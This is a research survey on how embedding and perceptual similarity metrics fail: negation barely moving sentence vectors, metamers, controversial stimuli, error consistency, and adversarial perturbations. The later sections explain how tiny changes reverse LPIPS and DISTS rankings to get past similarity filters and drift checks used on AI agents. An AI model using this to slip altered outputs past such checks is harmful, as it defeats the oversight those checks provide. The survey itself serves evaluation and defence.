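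*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a metric of the same name that lets different words match if they mean similar things. A network called BERT gives each token (a word or part of a word) a vector that depends on the words around it. The metric finds the most similar reference token for each token in the new text and averages these similarities to get the precision, P. It then matches each reference token to the new text in the same way to get the recall, R, and the score is 2PR/(P + R) (*WRDScore*, 2024). On the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, BERTScore correlated better with human judgments than earlier metrics did.

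Even so, an added "not" costs little. Suppose the seven shared words of the headline match perfectly and "not" finds no counterpart better than 0.5. The precision is then 7.5/8, or 0.94, the recall is 1, and the score is 0.97. (In practice "not" would also change the vectors of the words near it, so the real score would be somewhat lower.)

### How a sentence becomes one vector

Most similarity checks on text use a sentence embedding, a single vector for the whole text. The network produces a vector for each token, so the software has to reduce these to one. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) lists the two standard ways to do this as averaging all the token vectors (mean pooling) and keeping only the last one.

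Averaging token vectors dilutes the effect of a single word. If nine tokens average to (1, 0) and "not" adds a tenth vector, (0, 1), the new average is (0.9, 0.1), and its cosine with the old one is 0.994. In a 44-token sentence, the cosine would be 0.9997. This arithmetic assumes the other vectors stay fixed, but a network could learn to change all of them when a sentence contains "not". Averaging is probably not the main problem, because Rizwan and colleagues found that averaged vectors were generally better than last-token vectors at telling paraphrases from sentences that merely shared words.

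The training probably matters more. Developers usually train embedding models contrastively, which pulls together the vectors of matching texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and pushes apart the vectors of texts that don't match. Most of the non-matching texts are about something else, so the network can usually distinguish them from the match by topic and vocabulary. It rarely has to use the word "not", which occurs in texts on every topic.

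Rizwan and colleagues suggest that a shortcut of this kind explains their results. They gave models a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that used many of the same words but meant something different. A model succeeded if it placed the sentence and its paraphrase closer together than either was to the distractor. Two recent embedding models did this almost perfectly when the distractor named a different person or thing, but struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

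Older word embeddings show the influence of shared contexts more directly, because they learn from which words occur near each other. "Car" and "road" often occur together, though they are not alike, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences. *One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) reports that these embeddings had correlations of 0.74 to 0.81 with human ratings of how related two words are (MEN-3000), but only 0.37 to 0.48 with ratings of similarity in the strict sense (SimLex-999).

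Spelling also affects how language models represent words. Across nine models, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that the internal representations of one word used in two senses overlap more than those of two words with the same meaning. *Position* (2025), which argues that embeddings should capture implied meaning, reports that modern models clearly beat a simple bag of tokens on ordinary benchmarks but lose nearly all of that lead on tests of attitude, social meaning and what a speaker implies.

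These tests depend on someone's judgment of what a text means. Physical quantities avoid that problem, because 1 meter is objectively closer to 2 meters than to 7. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 embedding models on short phrases giving lengths, masses, volumes and times. On average the models ranked 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best model reached 75%. Two popular models placed 2.5 meters closer to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both end in ".5". Larger models didn't do much better. In the Qwen3 family, the largest scored 68.8% and the smallest 69.4%. Bare phrases like these are unusual input for a sentence model, but a drift check on a dosage or a spending limit would have to detect this kind of change.

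### The Aligned Machine benchmark

In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) compared embeddings directly with people's judgments. Their website showed visitors two pairs of items and asked which pair was more similar in meaning. The items were single words from SimLex-999 or photographs representing those words, so a comparison could involve only words, only pictures or a mixture. The 115 participants made 25 choices each, 2,875 in all. The researchers then checked whether each of 12 models gave the higher cosine similarity to the pair that people had chosen.

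Seven text models matched human judgments on 57% to 69% of comparisons, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did best. Five multimodal models, which embed both pictures and text, matched them on about 52% to 57%. Guessing would give 50%, so these results look poor.

But people also disagreed with each other. Of the 161 comparisons that exactly two people answered, they agreed on 85, or 52.8%. Li and colleagues report this as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Chance agreement here is about 50%, so kappa is (0.528 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.056. For comparisons with exactly three answers, the equivalent figure was 0.077. The questions may have been too hard, because the researchers paired words at random. A participant might have had to decide whether "bread" and "captain" are more alike than "river" and "anger".

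These kappas mostly describe the mixed comparisons, which numbered 672, compared with 100 word-only and 100 picture-only ones. Participants saw the three kinds about equally often, so a word-only comparison got about nine answers on average and a mixed one got fewer than 1.5. On mixed comparisons, the multimodal models scored 51.5% to 56.1%, about the rate at which two people agreed. Such data can hardly show whether a model is right or wrong.

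For comparisons that at least six people answered, nearly all of which must be word-only or picture-only, the spread of answers implies that two people agreed roughly 56% to 63% of the time, close to the text models' scores. Disagreement among people might therefore account for much of the text models' shortfall, but the data aren't enough to determine how much. The paper doesn't report agreement for word-only comparisons separately. It also describes scoring models against individual answers in one place and against the majority answer in another, and the second method has a much higher maximum possible score.

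Every multimodal model did worst on the word-only comparisons, with some scoring below 50%. The participants are less likely to be the cause, because the text models did better on the same questions and the same human answers. These results concern isolated words, which some sentence models handle badly. Ranjan found that putting a short prompt such as "Represent the semantic concept:" before each word raised text-embedding-3-large's correlation with SimLex ratings from 0.566 to 0.654. The correlation for voyage-3, another commercial model, rose from −0.071 to 0.587. Li and colleagues don't mention using a prompt, so the input format may explain part of the shortfall. The benchmark also doesn't show how well the models compare whole sentences.

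### Why "not" barely moves a vector

Negation is the best-studied case in which a small change of wording reverses the meaning of a sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence from US federal regulations, which states that "additional funding may be available in Fiscal Year 2001" for certain grants. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be" gave 0.98. No similarity threshold would let a drift check pass the harmless edit and block the negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) audits checks of this type in AI agents.

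This result comes from one sentence in one embedding model, SONAR. The comparison is slightly uneven because the harmless edit adds two words and the negation adds only one. The negation also doesn't fully reverse the meaning, since "may be available" and "may not be available" can both be true, although a scholar planning to apply for a grant would read them very differently.

Cao tested negation on a larger scale with sentence pairs from STSB, the collection that includes the polar bear headlines. He used software to negate the first sentence of each pair, then checked whether eight widely used embedding models placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. When people had rated the partner as very similar (above 0.8), the models put the negation closer in about 23% of cases. For partners rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they did so in about 52%. For partners rated below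 0.2, the figure was 99%, but that is not clearly a mistake, because "The horse is not white" arguably has more in common with "The horse is white" than a sentence about the stock market does.

No one asked people to rate the negated sentences, so the study doesn't show how people would have scored them. Under the instructions for the original ratings, a rater could defend either 0.2 or 0.6 for a negated sentence. On that scale, 0 means that two sentences are on different topics, 0.2 that they share only a topic, and 0.6 that they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. Cao points out that the scale gives credit for a shared topic and doesn't mention negation. Training models on such ratings, or choosing models that match them, therefore does little to favor those that treat "not" as decisive.

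Negation also has a small effect compared with other one-word changes. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) compared negating a description with replacing one of the sounds in it, using models that match text with sound recordings. Measured by cosine distance, negation moved the text's vector 30% as far as the replacement did, averaged over five versions of one model, and only 12% as far in another model.

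Researchers have tried to correct this in training. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) builds its training examples from 50,000 ordinary sentences. For "I will go to school", training pulls "I will probably go to school" closer and pushes "I will not go to school" away. All three sentences share a topic, so the network can't use topic to separate them. Cao worries that such training could make a model worse at search and other tasks that depend on topic, and he proposes changing how software compares the model's vectors instead of retraining the model.

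### Is negation missing from the vector?

Cao measured which embedding dimensions contributed most to scoring a paraphrase above a negation, and gave those dimensions more weight in the cosine. On the STSB sentences, this raised the models' accuracy at picking the paraphrase over the negation from 77.3% to 81.9%, but slightly lowered their correlation with the human ratings, from 86.6 to 85.7 on a scale of 100. A developer who judged the metric only by its correlation with those ratings would therefore have rejected an improvement that a drift check needs.

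The gains were larger on a harder test, in which models had to pick the right paraphrase from three sentences that mixed negations with opposites, such as "not bad" for "good". Two older models did no better than guessing, which gives 33%. The eight newer models averaged 59%, and reweighting with 200 training examples raised this to 74%. A much larger model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, reached 82% without reweighting and 87% with it. These models' vectors evidently contained information about negation that plain cosine similarity mostly did not reflect.

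Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, reached a similar conclusion about dual encoders, which turn pictures and text into vectors with separate networks and compare the vectors with a dot product. They tested CLIP on photographs of everyday objects. For requests such as "a dog", CLIP ranked a photograph with the object above one without it 88% of the time. It ranked the photographs almost the same way for "no dog" (a correlation of 0.94), so photographs of dogs still came first.

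To find out why, the researchers split the text vector of each request into a combination of the vectors for the objects it named and a remainder. The remainder did encode the negation. The change from "X" to "not X" pointed in a similar direction for different objects (an average cosine of 0.62), and usually in the correct direction. But the part for the named objects dominated the score. For requests with "no", CLIP ranked a photograph without the object above one with it only 12% of the time. Enlarging the remainder raised that to about 66%.

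The explanation doesn't cover every kind of negation. For "neither A nor B", the remainder was higher for photographs containing the objects, so enlarging it could not help. 66% is also well short of reliable. Still, five versions of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to handle negation or sentence structure scored only 9% to 19% on "no X", which suggests that retraining had not fixed how the score combines the evidence. Alshehri and colleagues also tried a simple rule, which took CLIP's evidence that the object was present, expressed as a probability p, and used 1 − p as the score for "no X". This ranked photographs correctly 88.7% of the time. Software using the rule must first work out what the request excludes, and the researchers tested only requests about one or two objects.

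Models that generate text seem to have a related problem. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that adding a negation consistently shifted models' preferences between two answers in the right direction, but often not enough to reverse them.

Reweighting an embedding's dimensions doesn't fix every failure. When Opitz and Michail fitted new weights to the dimensions of their 24 models to predict physical distances, average accuracy on new pairs rose only from 66.9% to 68.4%, and no model got above 76%. The vectors may lack information about quantities, or hold it in a form that reweighting can't extract, so a developer can't assume that a better formula will recover whatever a sentence model seems to miss.

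### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Reweighting works because stretching some dimensions changes the angles between vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that some training methods don't determine how much each dimension is stretched, which makes the cosine similarities arbitrary.

They studied matrix factorisation, a method that recommendation systems use. The model assigns a vector to each user and each item, such as a film, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose a user has the vector (3, 1) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 4 and 2, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we double the first coordinate of each film's vector and halve the second, and do the reverse for the user, the user's vector becomes (1.5, 2) and the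 films' vectors become (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the films is now 0.88.

Whether this matters depends on the training objective. Developers usually add a penalty on large values to keep a model from fitting noise. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two tables of vectors, both versions of the example get the same result, and the data give no reason to prefer either. If the vectors also have as many dimensions as there are items, then one permissible stretching gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies to each table separately, the stretching is fixed and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues add that unique cosines are not necessarily the best measure of similarity.

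Their proof covers only linear models. They expect, but didn't show, that deep networks have similar or worse problems, because different layers may have different penalties. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the proof but argues that it doesn't apply to most modern sentence models. Contrastive training normally scales every vector to length 1 before computing the error, so the error depends on the angles between vectors, and stretching a dimension would change it. Scaling the vectors only after training doesn't help, because training has already settled on an arbitrary stretch.

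This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, and it means developers should check how a model was trained before relying on its cosines. Bouhsine also says that the cosines of sentence models trained this way reflect genuine relationships of meaning. That doesn't follow, because training can fix the angle between two sentences' embeddings and still make it depend mostly on the sentences' topic and wording. Opitz and Michail's models were contrastively trained, and two of them still put 2.5 meters closer to 7.5 than to 3.

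## What do models treat as the same that people see as different?

Collections such as BAPPS and NIGHTS show how often a metric agrees with people on the items they contain, but a model can do well on those items by relying on cues that fail elsewhere. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) give the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could get the right answer from traces the camera leaves in the picture. Ordinary test photographs contain the same traces, so they wouldn't reveal that the network relies on them. Researchers have therefore developed ways to build inputs on which a model and people disagree.

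Some pictures that look different to people are bound to get the same embedding, because a network discards information when it turns a picture into an embedding. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high holds 150,528 numbers, and a typical embedding holds about 2,000. A change to the input that leaves the embedding the same is called an invariance. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to count invariances. If an input has d numbers, and small changes to it can move the output in only r independent directions, then d − r independent directions of change barely affect the output. Suppose a model takes three numbers a, b and c and returns a + b and c. Here d is 3 and r is 2, and the one change that leaves the output the same is to raise a and lower b by the same amount. The picture has well over 100,000 independent directions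 of change that barely affect its embedding.

People also ignore some differences when they recognise objects. For example, they can recognise a chair from almost any angle. How useful a model is for measuring similarity depends on whether it ignores the same differences that people do.

### Model metamers

Vision scientists call physically different stimuli metamers if an observer can't tell them apart. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical, which helped researchers discover that human colour vision relies on three types of sensor. Jenelle Feather and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2019. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested it on a wide range of vision and hearing models in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

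To make a model metamer, the software runs a photograph through a network and records the activations at one stage. It then runs an image of random noise through the same network and measures how far the noise image's activations at that stage are from the photograph's. It adjusts the noise image's pixels slightly to reduce this distance, leaving the network unchanged, and repeats until the two sets of activations nearly match. Later stages are computed only from earlier ones, so they match as well, including the final label. The researchers accepted a metamer only if its activations matched far more closely than those of random pairs of training items and the network gave both inputs the same label.

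They then asked people to assign each metamer to one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair, to test whether a metamer of a dog photograph still looked like a dog. They didn't ask whether it looked identical to the photograph, because people could notice differences that have nothing to do with recognising objects.

Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. Many from late stages looked like noise, and people's answers fell close to chance (one in 16), even though the network still gave the original label. This happened with all ten standard vision networks. Two speech networks gave a similar result when people heard a two-second clip and identified the word in the middle from 793 options. Vision networks trained without labels also failed this way, as did those trained on restyled pictures to reduce the networks' reliance on texture.

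Noise that a network labels as a dog will rarely turn up in ordinary use, so these results don't measure a check's everyday error rate. They do show that two inputs can match almost perfectly in a network's late stages without looking or sounding alike to people, which is a problem for any check that relies on a final embedding alone. LPIPS is probably less prone to this failure because it also compares early layers, though those have other faults. Passing the metamer test also proves little by itself, since a model that copied its input would pass, as Feather and colleagues point out.

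### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to tiny, deliberately chosen changes. At each training step, software finds a small change that pushes the network towards a wrong label, then trains the network to give the changed picture its original label. Feather and colleagues found that this made the metamers of every vision network they tried easier for people to recognise. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Metamers from the networks' late stages were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs, even after adversarial training.

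Robustness to tiny changes doesn't seem to explain what makes metamers recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but the one that smoothed its feature maps before shrinking them gave much more recognisable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. A robustness test looks for changes that alter the network's answer but not people's, and a metamer test looks for the reverse, so a network can improve on one without improving on the other.

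Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for invariances among more natural-looking pictures. Their software uses an image generator to find pictures that differ as much as possible from a reference at one layer of a network but still strongly activate a chosen output unit, such as the one for "cup". Twenty-five people then sorted the pictures into 12 categories. When the search changed the pixels as much as possible, people recognised the pictures from adversarially trained networks more easily than those from standard ones. This advantage shrank when the search targeted the deep layers instead, which mostly altered texture and pose. Adversarial training therefore seems to help more with changes in brightness and contrast than with the changes that distinguish one drawing of a character from another.

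### Metamers across networks, and metamers guided by people

Many of these invariances are specific to a single network. When Feather and colleagues tested other networks on one network's late-stage metamers, the others generally failed to recognise them. Across stages and models, people tended to recognise the same metamers that other networks did.

If so, a metamer, or picture adjusted to match a reference inside a network, should keep more of what people need to recognise it when it matches in several networks at once. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by cycling through a group of networks and adjusting the picture for ten steps on each. They used convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, and transformers, which relate all its parts to one another. Late-layer metamers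 from groups of convolutional networks stayed recognisable to other networks. The paper gives an average accuracy of 42% for late layers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Metamers from groups of transformers did worse, even when adversarial training made them look natural. The scores came from about 25 other networks, not human participants, so the benefit for people is still unmeasured.

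In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) used people's answers to guide the search. They started with a photograph and changed it along directions defined by one layer of an adversarially trained network. A participant saw the original and the changed picture in random order, then one of them again, and said which one had been repeated. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and one mistake made it larger. This procedure settles where participants have a 50% chance of answering correctly twice in a row, which means 70.7% correct on each trial (0.707² ≈ 0.5).

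Changes in first-layer features had to alter the picture more than changes in middle-layer or last-layer features before the eight participants noticed them, so the network's first layer reacts to differences that people overlook. This is compatible with Feather's finding that late layers did worst, because Kamao and colleagues tested whether people notice changes in the features a layer contains, whereas Feather and colleagues tested whether those features are enough to recognise the item. Late layers can contain features that people notice and still leave out much of what people see.

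The experiment also tested similarity metrics directly. At the end of the search, people found all the changed pictures about equally hard to tell from their originals, so a metric that followed human perception should have given them similar scores. But SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS all scored the pictures with first-layer changes as less similar to their originals than the rest. This adds to Seidler's evidence that one threshold can't suit every kind of change. The pictures appeared for only a fifth of a second, well to the side of where participants were looking, so the differences might be larger or smaller in normal viewing.

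### When a model ignores too much

A model has excessive invariance if its output stays the same when an item changes enough that people would call it something else. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with a network that can be run backwards to recover its input from its output. While most classifiers reduce a picture to a score for each class and lose the other information, this network outputs as many numbers as the picture contains. Of these, 1,000 are the class scores, and the rest play no part in the decision.

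The researchers combined a network's class scores for one picture with its remaining outputs for another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the first picture's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. The network's error rate was 29.5%, slightly lower than ResNet-18's, so it was not an especially poor classifier. An approximate version of the method also worked on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't be run in reverse.

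Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training goal, which rewards a network for finding just enough evidence to label its training pictures. Once a few features are enough, training doesn't push the network to use the others. They propose a second goal, which penalises the network if another classifier can work out the label from the numbers the network doesn't use for labelling.

Making a network ignore small changes can make excessive invariance worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that turns into a 5 when 20 pixels change. Suppose sliding the 3 slightly sideways changes 60 pixels (an invented figure). People still read the shifted digit as a 3. A model that ignores every change of up to 60 pixels will also read it correctly, but it will read the 5 as a 3. Lowering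 the limit below 20 pixels removes that error, but then the model may misread the shifted 3. No limit avoids both problems, because the change that matters to people affects fewer pixels than the shift does.

The same argument applies to the funding regulation in the previous section. The harmless edit was longer than the negation, so a drift check that ignored every edit of that length or shorter would also ignore the negation.

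Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their software changed a small number of pixels in each of 100 digits, and in 55 cases at least 70% of the people who judged the result agreed on a new digit. On those digits, an ordinary network gave the new reading 80% of the time, while a network designed to resist changes to a few pixels did so only 38% of the time.

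A mathematical guarantee of accuracy didn't prevent this mistake. Another research team had proved that their network would label at least 87% of test digits correctly, even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A member of Tramèr's team then altered 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit, and the network agreed with people on 12% of them. The proof was valid, but it counted the original label as correct after any change of this size, even if the digit now looked like a different one.

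These experiments used tiny pictures of digits because researchers had not yet managed to make networks resist large changes to photographs. The mismatch between distance and meaning exists in photographs too. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and the result was as far from the original in Euclidean distance as a copy with random noise that people can barely see. Their results are compatible with the benefits Feather found from adversarial training, because Tramèr and colleagues studied a network's final label under changes of limited size, while Feather's metamers match a whole layer of activations with no limit on the change.

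A better distance measure than pixel counts would ease the trade-off, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always put two items of the same class closer together than two items of different classes, anyone could classify a new item by finding the nearest of a set of labelled examples, one from each class. By the same reasoning, a metric that always placed two pictures of one cartoon character closer together than pictures of different characters would be a perfect recogniser of characters.

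### Pictures built to make models disagree

Metamers expose the invariances of one model at a time. Showing people items on which two models give conflicting results is a more efficient way to choose between them. In 2008 Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli introduced maximum differentiation, which does this for metrics that return a single score. Software changes a picture to make one metric's score as high or as low as possible while holding the other's fixed, then swaps the metrics' roles, and people judge the results. A metric has missed a visible difference if it gives two pictures the same score but people see one as much further from the original.

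A strip of four pixels with brightness values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 can be changed in two ways that give the same mean squared error, 0.01. One adds 0.1 to every pixel, and the other moves every pixel 0.1 towards the middle, to 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7. By the simplified formula given earlier, SSIM scores the brighter strip at 0.98 and the lower-contrast one at 0.92. If people judge the brighter strip closer to the original, the example supports SSIM, and if they judge the two equally close, it supports squared error. A whole picture has far more pixels to adjust, so a search can find much larger disagreements between the two metrics.

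Golan and colleagues extended this approach to models that name what is in a picture. Their software looks for controversial stimuli, such as a picture that model A confidently labels a 7 and model B a 3. It gives each picture the score

c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A assigns to a 7 being present, and so on. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.15 to a 7, the four values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, so the score is 0.8. The score is high only if both models are confident and contradict each other. The software starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score, and the researchers treated 0.75 as high enough. At least one of the models must be wrong about such a picture, and nobody has to decide the correct answer in advance.

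The researchers made 720 controversial pictures from nine digit-reading models and mixed them with 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated how likely each picture was to contain each digit. When both models in a pair had learned only to assign labels, the pictures often looked meaningless to people, so neither model was right. The best predictor of people's ratings was a generative model, which learns what each digit looks like. In a second experiment, 60 people judged small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the best predictor was a model trained both to label pictures and to learn what they look like. This fits the later finding by Chang Ortega and colleagues that models trained on a mixture of the two goals come closest to human behaviour. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

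On ordinary pictures alone, some models trained only to assign labels predicted people's answers better than the overall winners did. A researcher who had tested only ordinary digits or photographs would therefore have chosen a model that did worse on the controversial images. Ordinary pictures still matter, since they make up most of what a check will process, and controversial stimuli can't reveal mistakes that both models share. But a developer choosing between two similarity metrics with nearly equal scores on NIGHTS could learn more from a few hundred pairs on which the metrics disagree than from thousands on which they agree.

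### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

Another way to compare people and models is by which items they mistake for something else. The table below gives an invented confusion matrix for two systems that each label ten bears, ten cats and ten books. Each cell gives system A's count, then system B's.

| True item | Labelled bear | Labelled cat | Labelled book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 6 / 6 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
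| Cat | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Book | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 |

Both systems label 26 of the 30 items correctly (87%). But system A mislabels four bears as cats, a mistake a person might make in poor light, while system B mislabels four bears as books.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compares systems by whether they make mistakes on the same items, a measure called error consistency. Two accurate systems will often be right together by chance, so the measure uses Cohen's kappa to correct for this, as Li and colleagues did for their participants. If the systems' accuracies are p and q, the agreement expected by chance is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 0.77 for systems A and B. If A and B mislabel the same four bears, they are right or wrong together on all 30 items, and kappa is 1. If they mislabel different bears, they match on only 22 items, slightly fewer than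 expected by chance, and kappa is −0.15.

Geirhos and colleagues used this measure to compare ten people with 16 convolutional networks. In one experiment, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331, but people and the network ResNet-50 had only 0.068. People and CORnet-S, which Zhao and colleagues used and which is modelled on the primate visual system, had 0.066. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had 0.711, so the two networks made very similar mistakes despite their different designs. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were more consistent with people on silhouettes, but not on these pictures or on line drawings.

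Error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right. In the example, A and B get a perfect score if they mislabel the same bears, even though one calls them cats and the other books. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed two measures that also depend on which wrong answers the systems give. One of them, misclassification agreement, uses kappa to measure how far two systems agree on the wrong label, counting only the items both got wrong. It is 0 for A and B because they never choose the same wrong label.

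Class-level error similarity instead compares how two systems' mistakes are spread over the wrong labels within each true class. It needs only the two confusion matrices, so it also works if the systems saw different pictures or the individual answers are lost. The paper's definition weights each class by its raw number of errors, so a larger test gives a lower similarity even if the pattern of mistakes stays the same. Scores from tests of different sizes therefore aren't directly comparable.

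Xu and colleagues compared people, convolutional networks and transformers, and found that misclassification agreement tended to be higher between two people or two models than between a person and a model. This suggests that people and models tend to choose different wrong answers even when both fail on the same picture.

Networks' shared mistakes also make a second metric less useful as a backup. Suppose two checks are each wrong about 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 1% of items. With an error consistency of 0.71, as for the two networks in Geirhos's experiment, both would be wrong on about 7.4%, compared with 1.6% at a consistency of 0.07, as for ResNet-50 and people. These consistencies come from object recognition, and similarity checks may have different error patterns, so a developer can measure error consistency on the relevant items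 before relying on a second network to catch the first one's mistakes.

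## How do tiny deliberate changes to an input mislead a similarity metric?

A change too small for people to see can greatly alter a network's output. Researchers call a picture or text with such a change an adversarial example. This mismatch is easier to exploit than the opposite one, found in metamers, which look different to people but match inside a network.

A colour patch 64 pixels wide and high holds 12,288 numbers. Suppose a feature in a network multiplies each number by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If we change every number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and choose the directions at random, the effects mostly cancel out and the feature typically moves by about 0.01. If we instead raise the numbers that are multiplied by 0.01 and lower the rest, the effects add up and the feature moves by 1.23, more than 100 times as far. A real network is much more complicated,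 but it responds to very small changes much as this sum does, and anyone with a copy of the network can calculate the most damaging direction for each pixel. LPIPS and DreamSim compare features of this kind, so they share this weakness.

Researchers usually state the problem with a triplet. Let x be a reference picture and a and b two other versions of it, and suppose that people and the metric d both find a closer to x, so d(x, a) < d(x, b). An attack succeeds if it finds a change δ, too small to see, for which

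d(x, a + δ) > d(x, b).

People would still choose a, but the metric now ranks b as closer. Researchers need a mathematical condition to stand in for "too small to see", so they limit either the change to any single colour value or the Euclidean length of the whole change.

### Reversing clear choices

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tried to reverse each metric's ranking by altering the version closer to the reference. They used only the 12,227 BAPPS triplets on which all five people had picked the same version, so human disagreement can't explain a reversal. In one test they could change every colour value by up to about 4 of 255 brightness levels, and in another they changed a single pixel by a larger amount. The last two columns give the percentage of each metric's correct rankings that these changes reversed.

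| Metric | Agreement before attack (%) | Reversed by many small changes (%) | Reversed by one pixel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 79.7 | 24 | 43 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 54 | 18 |
| WaDIQaM-FR (a neural metric) | 83.3 | 100 | 31 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 92.4 | 78 | 82 |
| LPIPS (VGG version) | 89.8 | 88 | 66 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 21 | 67 |

LPIPS agreed with people most often before the attack, but its choices were among the easiest to reverse. DISTS agreed with them nearly as often and resisted small changes much better, though changing one pixel still reversed two-thirds of its choices. How robust a metric looks therefore depends on the attack.

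The rates also depend on how far apart the two versions are initially. On larger pictures from the PieAPP collection, where more than 85% of people preferred the same version, many small changes reversed 73% of LPIPS's correct choices and 4% of DISTS's. On the CLIC collection, the figures were 100% and 87%. In an automated check, outputs that already score close to the threshold will be the easiest to push across it.

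Attacks can also lower a distance. When the software altered the less similar version to make it score as closer, it reversed 60% of LPIPS's correct choices. Raising a distance would help an attacker get past a similarity filter, and lowering it would help them get past a drift check.

The study's evidence that people couldn't see the changes is weaker than its other evidence. Ghildyal and Liu inspected the pictures themselves and measured the pixel error, but did not ask participants to compare them. The many-pixel changes that reversed LPIPS's ranking had a typical size of only 1.3 brightness levels, so most were probably invisible, but a single changed pixel in a patch of 4,096 might be visible. A same-or-different test like the one in BAPPS would have shown whether people could see the changes.

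An attacker may not have a copy of the metric used in a check. To test whether this protects the check, the researchers took 2,726 pictures that they had warped slightly to reverse LPIPS's choices, and tested them on 18 other metrics or versions of metrics. The warping reversed 4% of the correct choices made by Euclidean distance, 6% of those made by DISTS, and 31% of those made by PIM, a metric trained on neighbouring video frames. Adding small brightness changes, also aimed at LPIPS, raised these figures to 12%, 33% and 39%. Keeping the metric secret therefore gives some protection, but an attack on one network often works on another.

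WaDIQaM-FR was among the metrics that best resisted attacks made for LPIPS. One of these attacks, warping, reversed 3% of its correct choices, whereas an attack designed for WaDIQaM-FR had reversed almost all. A developer who tests a metric only with attacks made for LPIPS could easily overestimate its resistance.

### Shifts of one or two pixels

Some metrics change their rankings even when nobody is attacking them. Cropping or resizing a picture can move its contents sideways by a pixel, and a metric that compares positions one by one may register the shift as a real difference.

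Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, first tested whether people notice when an image is shifted by a pixel or two. They showed 30 participants pairs of photographic patches, 256 pixels wide, and asked whether the two were the same. Participants called 80.7% of the pairs with a one-pixel shift the same, and 56.0% of those with a two-pixel shift. They also called 6.7% of the identical pairs different. Participants knew that some pairs were shifted, so people would probably notice less often in ordinary viewing.

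The researchers then shifted both candidate versions in the BAPPS triplets but not the reference. At the same patch size, a one-pixel shift reversed 2.8% of LPIPS's choices and 3.2% of SSIM's. On patches shrunk to 64 pixels, where one pixel is a larger part of the picture, the rates were 6.8% and 13.1%. These figures include triplets on which people disagreed, and some of the reversals may have been close calls. But a check run on a million pictures would still produce many reversals.

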